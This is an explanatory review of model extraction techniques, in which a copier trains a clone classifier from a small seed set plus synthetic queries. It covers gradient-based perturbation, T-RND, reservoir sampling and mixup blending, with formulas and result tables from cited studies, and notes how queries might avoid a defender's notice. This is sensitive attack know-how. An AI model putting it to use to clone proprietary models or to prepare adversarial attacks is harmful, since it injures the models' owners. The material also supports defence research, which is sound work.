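# Generating synthetic queries for model extraction from a small set of real samples

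## Copying a model with few real samples

Model extraction, which many papers call "model stealing", means training a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. Usually, a company has trained the original, called the target model, and sells access to its predictions while keeping the training data and the weights (the numbers set during training) secret. A customer can send the model an input, such as a photograph, and read its answer. Someone who collects enough pairs of inputs and answers can use them to train a clone model that imitates the target.

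The target model may return a hard label, which is only the predicted class ("cat"), or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class (0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog). A soft label reveals more because it also shows how close the target came to a different answer. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* and concluded that probabilities yield better clones than hard labels do. The query budget, the number of inputs the copier may send, also limits copying. Providers often charge per query, and they can cap traffic or monitor it, so sending many queries may attract notice.

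*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief avoids much of the expense of designing and training a good model. An attacker doing reconnaissance can inspect the copy's internals to prepare attacks on the target, such as adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause a wrong prediction) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

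### Between plentiful data and none

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the data that the attacker holds. Original data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. Problem-domain data share the subject but come from a different source, and non-problem-domain data are unrelated to the task. In the data-free case, the clone learns from no real data, and a generator network typically produces every input. Attacks that rely on artificial data usually need millions of queries, while most experiments in their review used fewer than 50,000.

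This classification considers the kind of data an attacker has but not the amount. An attacker may have genuine original data but far too little to train a clone. These few real samples are the seed set, and the remaining queries have to be synthetic. *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict setting in which the attacker gets 10% of the real data, or 1% for the largest dataset, and the target returns only hard labels.

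Real samples can be scarce in medical imaging because hospitals keep images confidential and labelling them takes expert knowledge. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that classifies ultrasound images for gallbladder cancer. The model's dataset holds 1,255 images from 218 patients. Synthetic queries matter most when an attacker has no substitute for such images, but here a public collection of ultrasound videos supplied 15,800 unlabelled frames, more than enough for a budget of 5,000 queries.

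An attack with a small seed set can also depend on far more data than the set contains if the clone starts from weights that someone else has trained on millions of photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers did not explicitly state the clone's starting weights, which makes it hard to judge how much data those attacks needed.

Recent surveys have no standard category for the few-sample case. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) separates stealing a model's function from stealing its architecture, and divides attacks on function into data-based and data-free. Its data-based class includes both attacks that expand a seed set by perturbing samples along the clone's gradient and attacks that use large public image collections. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks by mechanism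 into query-based, data-driven, side-channel and gradient-based, plus a group for particular types of data such as text and graphs. It splits the data-driven class into problem-domain, non-problem-domain and data-free attacks, much as the review by Oliynyk and colleagues does. *DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarking models, has the division that best fits the few-sample case, because it puts "seed sample-based" attacks in a separate class from substitute-data and data-free ones.

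### Accuracy and fidelity

How well a clone performs the task is different from how well it imitates the target. Let T be the target, C the clone, and x₁ to x_N the test inputs, with true classes y₁ to y_N. The function I(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ I(C(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

Fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ I(C(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ))

Take ten pictures, five of cats (C) and five of dogs (D), and a target that mistakes the last two dogs for cats:

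| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | | |
| Target | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | 8/10 | |
| Clone A | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Clone B | D | D | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | 8/10 | 6/10 |

Both clones match the target's accuracy. Clone A agrees with the target on every picture, including the two it gets wrong. Clone B gets those two right but makes two errors of its own, so it disagrees with the target on four pictures. Either clone would suit a thief who wants a working classifier, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack needs clone A. As Jagielski and colleagues point out, the two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect, because high fidelity requires copying its mistakes.

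Raj and colleagues trained two clones with the same architecture on gallbladder images, one using randomly chosen queries and the other using queries picked to cover the data evenly. The clone trained on random queries was less accurate (66.39% versus 71.31%) but agreed with the target more often (71.31% versus 68.85%). The scores are consistent with a test set of 122 images, in which case the difference in agreement is only three images.

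A clone that learns from examples cannot realistically be expected to reach perfect fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings, and the best copy reached 93.4%. Zhu and colleagues evaluate their attacks by fidelity, but Oliynyk and colleagues found no measure that all 47 papers report. They also sorted the papers by what the attacker knows, because they consider only attacks with the same starting knowledge fairly comparable. The largest of their 24 categories holds at most 11 papers. A fidelity of 70% in one paper and 80% in another may therefore be weak evidence of which method is better.

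### The query-and-retrain loop

The few-sample methods share a common procedure:

1. Send the seed set to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a first clone on these pairs.
3. Make new inputs from the seeds.
4. Send the new inputs to the target and record its labels.
5. Add the new pairs to the pool, retrain the clone on the whole pool, and return to step 3 until the query budget runs out.

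The methods differ most in step 3. Some use the current clone to decide how to alter a real sample. Others create new inputs without the clone. Mixup, for example, takes a weighted average of two real samples. In both cases, the new input comes without a true class, but it doesn't need one because fidelity depends on the target's output. The target will return some label even for a picture that no person could classify.

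Zhu and colleagues ran the loop for 20 rounds, with one new sample per seed in each round. One of their datasets has 3,900 items, so the attacker starts with 390 seeds. Labelling the seeds takes 390 queries and the 20 rounds take another 7,800, for a total of 8,190, far fewer than the millions that data-free attacks tend to use.

The same loop is also used in knowledge distillation, which trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, normally with the consent of the teacher's owner and to get a cheaper model. In the black-box version, the student's trainer sees only the teacher's outputs. In *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) start with a small set of unlabelled images, ask the teacher to label them and train a first student. They then pick synthetic images on which the student has low confidence,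 query the teacher about those and train again. Unlike the procedure in the list, theirs generates all the synthetic candidates at the start and only selects from them in later rounds. The algorithm is the same whether the teacher is a public web service or one's own obsolete model.

Experiments on black-box distillation are therefore evidence about extraction, even when the experimenter has a good purpose. *Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2022), for example, proposes copying a closed model so that people can inspect the copy's internals and check the original's robustness, fairness and safety. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) continues this line of work and cites both earlier papers.

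These results should be applied to model extraction with some care. Wang and colleagues use soft labels, which they found slightly better than hard ones, and they measure accuracy and its ratio to the teacher's accuracy rather than fidelity. The model's owner also consents to the copying, so does not try to detect the queries. Their small set of samples can still be large in absolute terms, with 80,000 images for a scene dataset that has 1.8 million training images.

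### Authenticity, uncertainty and diversity

When the query budget is limited, the choice of synthetic samples determines how good the clone becomes. Zhu and colleagues look for samples that have authenticity, meaning they closely resemble real data, and whose labels are worth a query. They divide the second requirement into uncertainty and diversity.

Each sample has its own uncertainty, which depends on the current clone. If the clone gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the target's label will probably match the clone's prediction. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the label is more likely to differ and so correct the clone. Researchers measure uncertainty in several ways. They may use the largest probability (0.9 against 0.5) or the gap between the top two (0.85 against 0.2), where a lower figure means more uncertainty. They may also use the entropy, −Σ p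 log p, which rises as the probabilities even out. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.39 in the first case and 1.03 in the second.

Diversity measures how much the queries in a set differ from one another. A set made up entirely of uncertain samples can still be a poor use of the query budget if those samples are too similar.

Possible inputs can be drawn as points on a flat sheet. Real cats form a cloud on the left, real dogs form a cloud on the right, and the clouds touch in the middle. The clone's decision boundary is a vertical line through the point where they touch, with "cat" predicted for anything to the left and "dog" for anything to the right. If twenty queries sit in a tight clump on that line where the clouds meet, all twenty resemble real inputs, and the clone is unsure about every one. But they are nearly the same input, so once the target has labelled the first, the other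 nineteen labels add very little. This set has authenticity and uncertainty but lacks diversity. Zhu and colleagues expect this outcome late in the loop for any method guided by the clone, since the boundary hardly moves between round 19 and round 20 and the new samples land where the old ones did.

Scattering the twenty points through both clouds makes them diverse again but less uncertain, because most of them now sit deep inside a class that the clone already predicts correctly. Spreading them along the line, far above and below the clouds, keeps them both uncertain and varied. But no real cat or dog lies out there, so the clone learns about regions that the test inputs never reach, and a defender who compares queries with normal traffic could detect the difference.

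### Graphs as inputs

Several of the methods work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In a water molecule, for example, the three atoms are nodes and the two bonds are edges. The adjacency matrix is a square table with a row and a column for each node, with 1 where two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere. With the atoms in the order hydrogen, oxygen, hydrogen, the rows are 0 1 0, 1 0 1 and 0 1 0. Each node also has node features, which are values that describe it, such as its chemical element. An induced subgraph is a chosen set of nodes together with every edge among them, so one containing the oxygen and one hydrogen also includes the bond between them. Graph classification assigns one class to the whole graph, such as whether a compound acts against lung cancer cells, while node classification assigns a class to each node. Both tasks usually use a graph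 neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's values from those of its neighbours. To classify a whole graph, the network then pools the values of all the nodes, for instance by averaging them.

Claims that an attacker has little data are harder to trust in node classification than in graph classification. In node classification, all the nodes may belong to one large graph. *Dagger* (2026) reports that, outside a few studies, the published code for such attacks in effect sends the target the full graph and only withholds the answers for most nodes. The attacker in these experiments therefore has more data than the attack papers describe. This mistake is less likely in graph classification because each query is a separate, complete graph.

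Zhu and colleagues also tested clones trained only on the seeds, using three types of graph neural network. On COIL-DEL, a set of graphs derived from images, the attacker had 390 seeds for 100 classes, fewer than four per class on average, and the clones agreed with their targets on only 21% to 23% of test graphs. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds with two classes, the attacker had 411 seeds and agreement was between 82% and 91%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would give about 50% agreement with two equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. Even so, synthetic queries have far more room to improve the clone on COIL-DEL than on NCI1.

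## Perturbing real samples along the clone's gradient

One way to expand a small seed set is to alter each real sample slightly, query the target with the altered version and repeat. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using a technique they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation on targets that returned only hard labels. They wanted the clone to make adversarial examples, so they cared more about matching the target's decision boundaries than about accuracy.

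In early experiments, clones trained on random noise failed to learn. The suspected reason is that noise doesn't resemble the inputs the target was built for. Trying every input is also infeasible, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 values per pixel. Starting from real samples keeps the queries closer to real data, and the current clone can supply a direction in which to move them.

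### One step of the method

The rule for making a new sample is:

x_new = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)])

- x is the old sample, written as a list of numbers (its features). For an image, these are the pixel values.
- F is the clone, which turns x into a probability for each class.
- J_F(x) is the clone's Jacobian at x, a table with one row per class and one column per feature. Each entry is a derivative: how fast the probability of that class rises or falls as that feature increases.
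- O(x) is the hard label that the target gave x. The square brackets pick out that class's row of the table.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so positive numbers become +1, negative numbers become −1 and zero stays zero.
- λ is the step size.

The copier computes every derivative on the clone and needs only labels from the target, so the target can be any kind of classifier, including one that isn't differentiable.

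Suppose the inputs have two features between 0 and 1 and belong to class A or B. The clone gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 2x₁ − x₂, so its decision boundary is the line z = 0. At the sample (0.6, 0.5), z is 0.7 and p is about 0.67. The derivative of p is 2p(1 − p), or about 0.44, for the first feature and −p(1 − p), or about −0.22, for the second. If the target also labels this sample A, the signs of these derivatives are +1 and −1, so with λ = 0.1 the new sample is (0.7, 0.4).

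The first feature has twice as much influence as the second, but both move by 0.1 because the rule uses only the signs of the gradient. At the new sample, p is 0.73, so the step moved the sample further into class A. If the target had labeled the original sample B, unlike the clone, the rule would have used the row for B, which has both signs reversed. The new sample would then be (0.5, 0.6), which is closer to the boundary, with p at 0.60. A negative λ has the same effect when the two models agree.

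### Doubling the pool

Each round applies this step to every sample in the pool and keeps the old samples, so the pool doubles. After ρ rounds, n seeds become n·2^ρ samples. For example, 150 seeds become 9,600 samples after six rounds. Zhu and colleagues' loop, which adds one new sample per original seed in each round, would reach 1,050 in the same number of rounds.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They uploaded 50,000 of the images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network on them without revealing the network's design. This target was 94.97% accurate. The researchers used two seed sets, one of 150 MNIST test images and one of 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad, ten for each class. They set λ to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and retrained the clone from scratch in every round.

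| Doublings | Samples from MNIST seeds | Clone accuracy | Samples from trackpad seeds | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

With the MNIST seeds, the clone's accuracy levels off after the fourth doubling, and the last 7,200 queries add less than one percentage point. The trackpad seeds do worse at every stage. The smaller number of samples cannot explain this, because 6,400 samples from the trackpad give a less accurate clone than 1,200 from MNIST.

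The weaker clone still worked for crafting adversarial examples. When the researchers changed each pixel by up to 0.3, the target misclassified 78.72% of the examples crafted with the weaker clone and 84.24% of those crafted with the better one.

A second test used a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. Clones reached 71.42% accuracy from 1,000 seeds and 60.12% from 500, though the 500-seed test also used a different clone architecture. Changing λ shifted accuracy on the digits by no more than 3%. Larger steps made training less stable, and smaller steps slowed progress.

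### Reservoir sampling and alternating steps

Doubling soon becomes expensive. With 100 seeds, ten rounds require 102,400 queries. In a follow-up, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, let the pool double for the first σ rounds and then perturbed only κ samples in each later round. They chose the κ samples by reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that every item has the same chance:

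1. Put the first κ samples of the pool into κ slots, numbered from 0.
2. For each later sample, at position i counting from 0, draw a random whole number r between 0 and i.
3. If r is less than κ, put the sample into slot r in place of the one already there. Otherwise, skip it.

With one slot and three samples, the second sample replaces the first with probability 1/2, and the third replaces whichever sample is in the slot with probability 1/3. Each sample therefore ends up in the slot with probability 1/3.

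The number of queries falls from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 10, the first three rounds bring the pool to 100 × 8 = 800 samples. The other seven add 400 × 7 = 2,800. The total is 3,600 queries, about 28 times fewer than 100 × 2^10 = 102,400.

The follow-up also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. After several steps in one direction, many pixel values go outside their allowed range and the copier has to clip them, so further steps change little. Reversing the sign avoids this and may also help by sending samples towards the boundary, as in the two-feature example.

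Papernot and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST from 100 seeds, with a neural network as the clone. The targets were another neural network and four simpler classifiers: logistic regression (the type in the two-feature example), a support vector machine (which places its boundary as far as possible from the training samples), a decision tree (which asks a series of threshold questions) and nearest neighbours (which takes the class of the most similar training samples). The figures are fidelity after nine rounds, in per cent:

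| Method | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Alternating sign | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Alternating sign and reservoir sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |

Alternating the sign helps against every target except the decision tree. Reservoir sampling loses much of this gain, but for three of the five targets the clone is still better than one trained with the plain method, and it needs only a small fraction of the queries. The decision tree is hard to copy with all three versions of the method. Papernot and colleagues suggest this is because the tree's output jumps at thresholds, while the clone's changes smoothly.

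### T-RND

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found a different fault in the plain method. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data with three classes and plotted six successive steps. After the first step, new samples began to land on top of old ones. A plain step always moves a sample toward the nearest other class, which produces the clumping that Zhu and colleagues expect when the clone's boundary barely moves between rounds.

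Their description of the plain method also differs from the 2016 formula. They add the sign of the gradient of the loss, which measures how badly the clone's prediction fits the target's label. Raising the loss lowers the probability of that label, so the step goes in the opposite direction to the 2016 one. In the two-feature example, it moves the sample from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6), towards the boundary. Papers that use the plain method as a baseline may therefore use either version.

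Their alternative, T-RND, picks a class c′ at random from those the target did not choose, and moves the sample towards it in m small steps:

x⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ʲ⁾ − (λ/m) · sgn(∇ₓL(F(x⁽ʲ⁾), c′))

L is the loss for class c′, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the features. Because of the minus sign, each small step lowers the loss and so raises the clone's probability for c′. The copier recalculates the gradient after each step.

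Random classes send the descendants of one seed in several directions, and small steps also vary how far each pixel moves. A single step moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative up or down by exactly λ. With four steps of 0.025, a pixel whose signs are +, +, − and + moves by only 0.05, while another may move by the full 0.1. Small steps make this difference only where the clone's boundary is curved. In the two-feature example the signs never change, so four small steps would end where one large step does.

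Because a sample can move towards several classes, the pool can grow faster. Juuti and colleagues let it quadruple each round, which turns 100 seeds into 102,400 samples in five rounds instead of the ten needed with doubling.

The attacks started with ten seeds per class, or 100 digits and 430 traffic signs. On MNIST, with 102,400 queries each, the plain method reached 95.1% agreement with the target and T-RND reached 97.9%. On the traffic signs, with about 110,000 queries, the plain method reached 16.9% and T-RND 47.6%. Agreement here is an F-score averaged over the classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. It is close to fidelity but not identical.

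Much of the improvement came from better training. The plain method used a fixed learning rate and few passes over the data. Juuti and colleagues chose these settings for T-RND by cross-validation, trying different values and scoring each on seeds held back from training. This raised agreement on MNIST from 40.0% to 82.9% when only the seeds were used.

A separate test used the same training procedure for every method and changed only the synthetic samples. The plain method scored 96.0% on MNIST and 39.6% on traffic signs. T-RND added 0.7 points on MNIST and 11.2 on traffic signs. Using random classes with one large step instead of several small ones lowered the traffic-sign score by 13.5 points, so T-RND's gain there depended on the small steps.

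A third method, COLOR, shifted the brightness of each colour channel at random, without using the clone. It did 7.1 points worse than the plain method on MNIST but 24.3 points better on traffic signs, more than twice T-RND's gain. The seed photographs varied widely in contrast, and Juuti and colleagues suspect that random colour changes helped bridge the gap between the seeds and the target's training images. If so, knowing how real inputs vary helped more on traffic signs than knowing the clone's gradient.

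### Use as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Wang and Luan call Jacobian-based augmentation seminal, and researchers still use it to test defences. *DeepTracer* includes it among the attacks a watermark should survive, and uses a small part of the target's own training set as seeds. In *RADEP*, Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against the version with random target classes. The attacker had 100 seeds and 10,000 queries for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and 1,000 seeds and 100,000 queries for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

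With hard labels and no defence, the clones' accuracy was 91.23% on MNIST, 79.33% on Fashion-MNIST and 42.80% on CIFAR-10. Training the target on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, which is one part of the defence, lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 42.05%. Because the attack did so poorly on CIFAR-10 even without a defence, there was little room to show that a defence works.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, ran all three methods from 100 seeds with 102,400 queries and hard labels. Their main subject is networks that compute with brief pulses, but they attacked ordinary networks for comparison. Fidelity against the ordinary networks, in per cent, was:

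| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.1 | 77.5 | 24.4 |
| T-RND | 98.4 | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| COLOR | 83.4 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

T-RND still slightly outperforms the plain method on all three datasets, but both do badly on colour photographs, where random colour shifts again do better. Random guessing would score about 10%.

Additional queries also have sharply diminishing returns. In a separate set of MNIST runs, the plain method's clone started at about 72% fidelity when trained on the seeds alone and reached 89.8% after 800 queries. The remaining 101,600 queries raised it to 96.3%.

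The plain method's score on MNIST varies widely between papers. Starting from 100 seeds, it scored 78% in the 2016 follow-up, 95% in Juuti and colleagues' experiments and 96% in Moshruba and Parsa's. The clone had the target's architecture in all three, but the training settings, the direction of the step and the number of rounds differed.

### Limited coverage and impossible inputs

Every sample these methods produce derives from a seed. After six doublings, each seed accounts for 64 samples, including itself. The other 63 consist of 6 samples one step from the seed, 15 two steps away, 20 three steps away, 15 four steps away, 6 five steps away and 1 six steps away. With λ = 0.1, a pixel in the sample six steps away can differ from the seed by as much as 0.6, but the sample is still the same image with a pattern of lighter and darker pixels on top. If the seeds are handwritten digits and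 none of the 7s has a bar through it, perturbation is unlikely to add one.

Juuti and colleagues measured how much more useful real samples are than synthetic ones. With 50 real images per class and no synthetic queries, their clones reached 93% agreement on MNIST and 47% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign result took 2,150 real images. Starting from 430 seeds, T-RND needed about 110,000 queries to match it. In the same tests, soft labels improved agreement by at most three points over hard labels, so the extra detail in the answers could not make up for a lack of inputs.

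The same problem appears with tabular data. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an attack called Autolycus, which changes known records (the seeds) one feature at a time. They argue that its coverage depends on the seeds and not on the query budget, because small changes can use up the queries near the seeds without reaching distant regions. Their version also generates records farther from the existing ones and searches for the boundary between records of opposite classes. On four datasets with continuous features, these two additions raised fidelity by an average of 5.9 points. Magara and colleagues tested them together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from wider coverage alone.

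On two datasets that contain only categories, the same additions lowered fidelity by 1.7 points. Arithmetic on categories has no clear meaning. If a table codes red as 1, green as 2 and blue as 3, a step of 0.1 from red leads to no colour, and a step of 1 leads to green only because someone numbered the colours in that order. Magara and colleagues discard category codes outside the permitted range and clip continuous values to the range seen in the data. This keeps each value possible, but the values can still combine into an impossible record, such as an age of 15 with a work history of 20 years.

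Querying impossible records uses up the budget on inputs the clone will never be tested on. Image queries can be impossible too. Moshruba and Parsa's attacks could produce negative pixel values on MNIST, where real values run from 0 to 1. Their pulse-based target treated these as 0, while the clone trained on the negative numbers, so the two models effectively received different images.

Small numerical steps are even harder to apply to text and graphs. No word lies one-tenth of the way from "good" to "bad" for a copier to use in a query. Adding 0.1 to an entry in a graph's adjacency matrix would create a tenth of an edge. Rounding the entry to 0 or 1 makes the graph valid again, but it either cancels the step or adds or removes a whole edge, which in a molecule is a chemical bond. Zhu and colleagues use graph versions of both methods as baselines, but these versions have to add or remove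 whole edges.

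## Mixing pairs of real samples by interpolation

Perturbation changes one seed at a time, so each new sample remains a variant of a single image. Mixup averages two seeds, and the result can lie far from both. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it as an aid to ordinary training, where it produces a new input and a new label together:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

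- xᵢ and xⱼ are two training samples.
- yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, written as lists with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.
- λ is the weight of the first sample, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in a picture of a cat and 100 in a picture of a dog. With λ = 0.7, its value in the blend is 170, and the blend's label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

The interpolated label is a guess, which assumes that the label changes steadily as one input is moved toward the other. The guess is often good enough to help. Mixup cut one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

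Someone copying a model needs only the first formula, because they can send the blend to the target and use its answer as the label.

The target's prediction can be very different from the blended label. Wang and colleagues' method, Active Mixup, combines mixup with a rule for choosing queries. One of their examples blends photographs of a hockey arena and a golf course from Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes. As the weight changes, the target's top prediction goes from hockey arena to baseball field to golf course, with baseball field at λ = 0.46. The second formula would have split the label between hockey arena and golf course, with no weight on baseball field.

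Zhang and colleagues count a network's prediction on an interpolated sample as a miss if it matches neither source class, and they found fewer misses in a network trained with mixup. In model extraction, the clone should reproduce the target's misses along with the rest of its behaviour. Misses may even give the clone information about a class that is absent from the real samples.

Unlike gradient steps, blending can't push a pixel outside the permitted range, because each blended value lies between the values in the two seeds. In tabular data, blends obey any linear rule that all the seeds obey. For example, if no seed has a work history longer than the person's age minus 15, no blend will either. Category codes and words are as much of a problem for blending as for gradient steps, and graphs need their own forms of mixup because two graphs rarely have matching nodes.

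### Manifold intrusion

In ordinary training, the guessed label for a blended sample can contradict real data. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, blend a handwritten 1 with a 5 and get an image that looks like an 8. Mixup labels this image half 1 and half 5, but the training set contains similar images labelled 8. The paper calls this conflict manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs.

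If a blend of samples from two classes matches a valid input, that input has one true class, but mixup splits its label between two classes, which may not include the true one. No classifier can fit both the true label and the mixed one. When Guo and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 to a fifth of its size, mixup with badly chosen weights did worse than no mixup.

Two blends can also produce the same point with different labels, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 4 on a line belong to class A, and 3 belongs to class B. The midpoint of 0 and 4 is 2, which mixup labels A. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is also 2, but mixup labels it half A and half B.

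Guo and colleagues respond by training an extra network to learn which mixing weights are safe. *GenLabel* (2022) relabels the blends using generative models. A copier can more simply have the target label them. If the target labels the mixture of 1 and 5 as an 8, the clone learns "8". A target that always gives the same answer to the same input also can't assign conflicting labels to the point 2.

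This removes the conflict, but the blend may still be a poor use of a query. The target was trained on real images, so its output for two overlaid scenes may reveal little about how it handles either scene alone.

Medina, Honeine and colleagues study this problem in knowledge distillation in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026). They compare the target's soft label for a blend, p, with the weighted average of its soft labels for the two source images, q. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when the two match. They then average this divergence over many pairs and divide by the entropy of p. A ratio above 1 means the mismatch exceeds the uncertainty in the target's soft label for the blend.

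Suppose the target is certain about the hockey arena and the golf course, but assigns their blend probabilities of 0.15 for hockey arena, 0.15 for golf course and 0.70 for baseball field. If the blend weights are 0.46 and 0.54, the divergence is about 1.21 and the entropy is 0.82, so the ratio is about 1.5.

Medina and colleagues conclude that the target's labels for blended inputs mostly reflect its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Mixup nevertheless made the clones more accurate on CIFAR and ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), and much less overconfident. Labels for unfamiliar inputs can therefore be useful even when they contain little information about how the classes relate. A copier should expect less benefit, though, because these clones had the target's full training set and also learned from true labels.

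The copy's quality also depends on how the owner trained the target, which the copier can't control. *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation* (2022) found that a target trained with mixup is a worse teacher, because mixup scatters its internal representations of similar classes.

### The pool of possible blends

A set of n seeds contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the seeds roughly quadruples the pairs. Wang and colleagues blend each pair at 11 weights, from 0.30 to 0.70 in steps of 0.04. With 2,000 seeds, this gives 1,999,000 pairs and 21,989,000 candidate images, which can be made without any queries.

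The weights are deliberately kept in the middle range because ordinary mixup draws λ from a distribution that can strongly favour values near 0 and 1. With the setting that Zhang and colleagues used for several ImageNet networks, only about 13% of the weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Most of the other blends are nearly identical to one seed image, so the target's output for them would add little to its label for that seed. A later distillation method discards blends that are too close to a seed.

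All 22 million candidates lie in the convex hull of the seeds, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is a filled triangle. Blending two of the points only produces points on the triangle's edges, so a point inside it must be a blend of all three.

The pool covers less of the hull than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call it a dense sampling. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. With only 2,000 seeds in so many dimensions, the blends of pairs will normally lie along the hull's edges, as they do in the triangle. This may not matter much in practice, since Zhang and colleagues found that blending three or more samples in ordinary training worked no better than blending pairs.

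The hull itself also leaves out almost all new photographs, because it has at most 1,999 dimensions. Wang and colleagues expect test images to lie in or near the hull if the seeds are diverse and representative, but a small seed set may be neither.

Blending seed images cannot produce some kinds of images. If every seed has a dark top-left corner, so does every blend. Blending an image of a cat on the left with one of a cat on the right gives two faint cats, not one solid cat in the middle. Blends also lose contrast. When two unrelated images have similar contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values in their blend is 71% to 76% of the original for weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

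### Choosing blends by the clone's confidence

A pool of 22 million is far too large for a budget of 40,000 queries. Active Mixup picks the blends about which the current clone is least confident. Its confidence in an input x is the largest probability it gives to any class:

C₁(x) = max_y P(y | x)

The lowest-scoring blends can't simply go to the target, because many would be near-duplicates. If the clone is unsure about a pair at λ = 0.50, it will probably be unsure at 0.46 and 0.54. Active Mixup therefore scores each pair by its least confident blend:

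C₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) = min_λ C₁(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ)

It then takes the pairs with the lowest scores and sends one blend from each.

Suppose the copier can afford three queries and has tried three weights for each pair:

| Pair | λ = 0.46 | λ = 0.50 | λ = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Ranking single images would select those with scores of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.39, two of which come from pair B. Ranking pairs selects the images with scores of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.45, one from each pair. The clone has to score every candidate, which takes computing time but no queries.

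Wang and colleagues compared Active Mixup with an earlier perturbation method that expands the seeds with adversarial examples. Both methods used the same seeds and number of queries, but the earlier one could also use the target's gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column for all real images gives the accuracy of a clone trained on the target's labels for the full training set.

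| Dataset | Seeds | Queries | Target | All real images | Active Mixup | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 24,000 | 99.29 | 99.05 | 98.74 | 80.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 48,000 | 90.80 | 87.79 | 80.90 | 68.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 83.07 | 80.01 | 74.60 | 40.58 |
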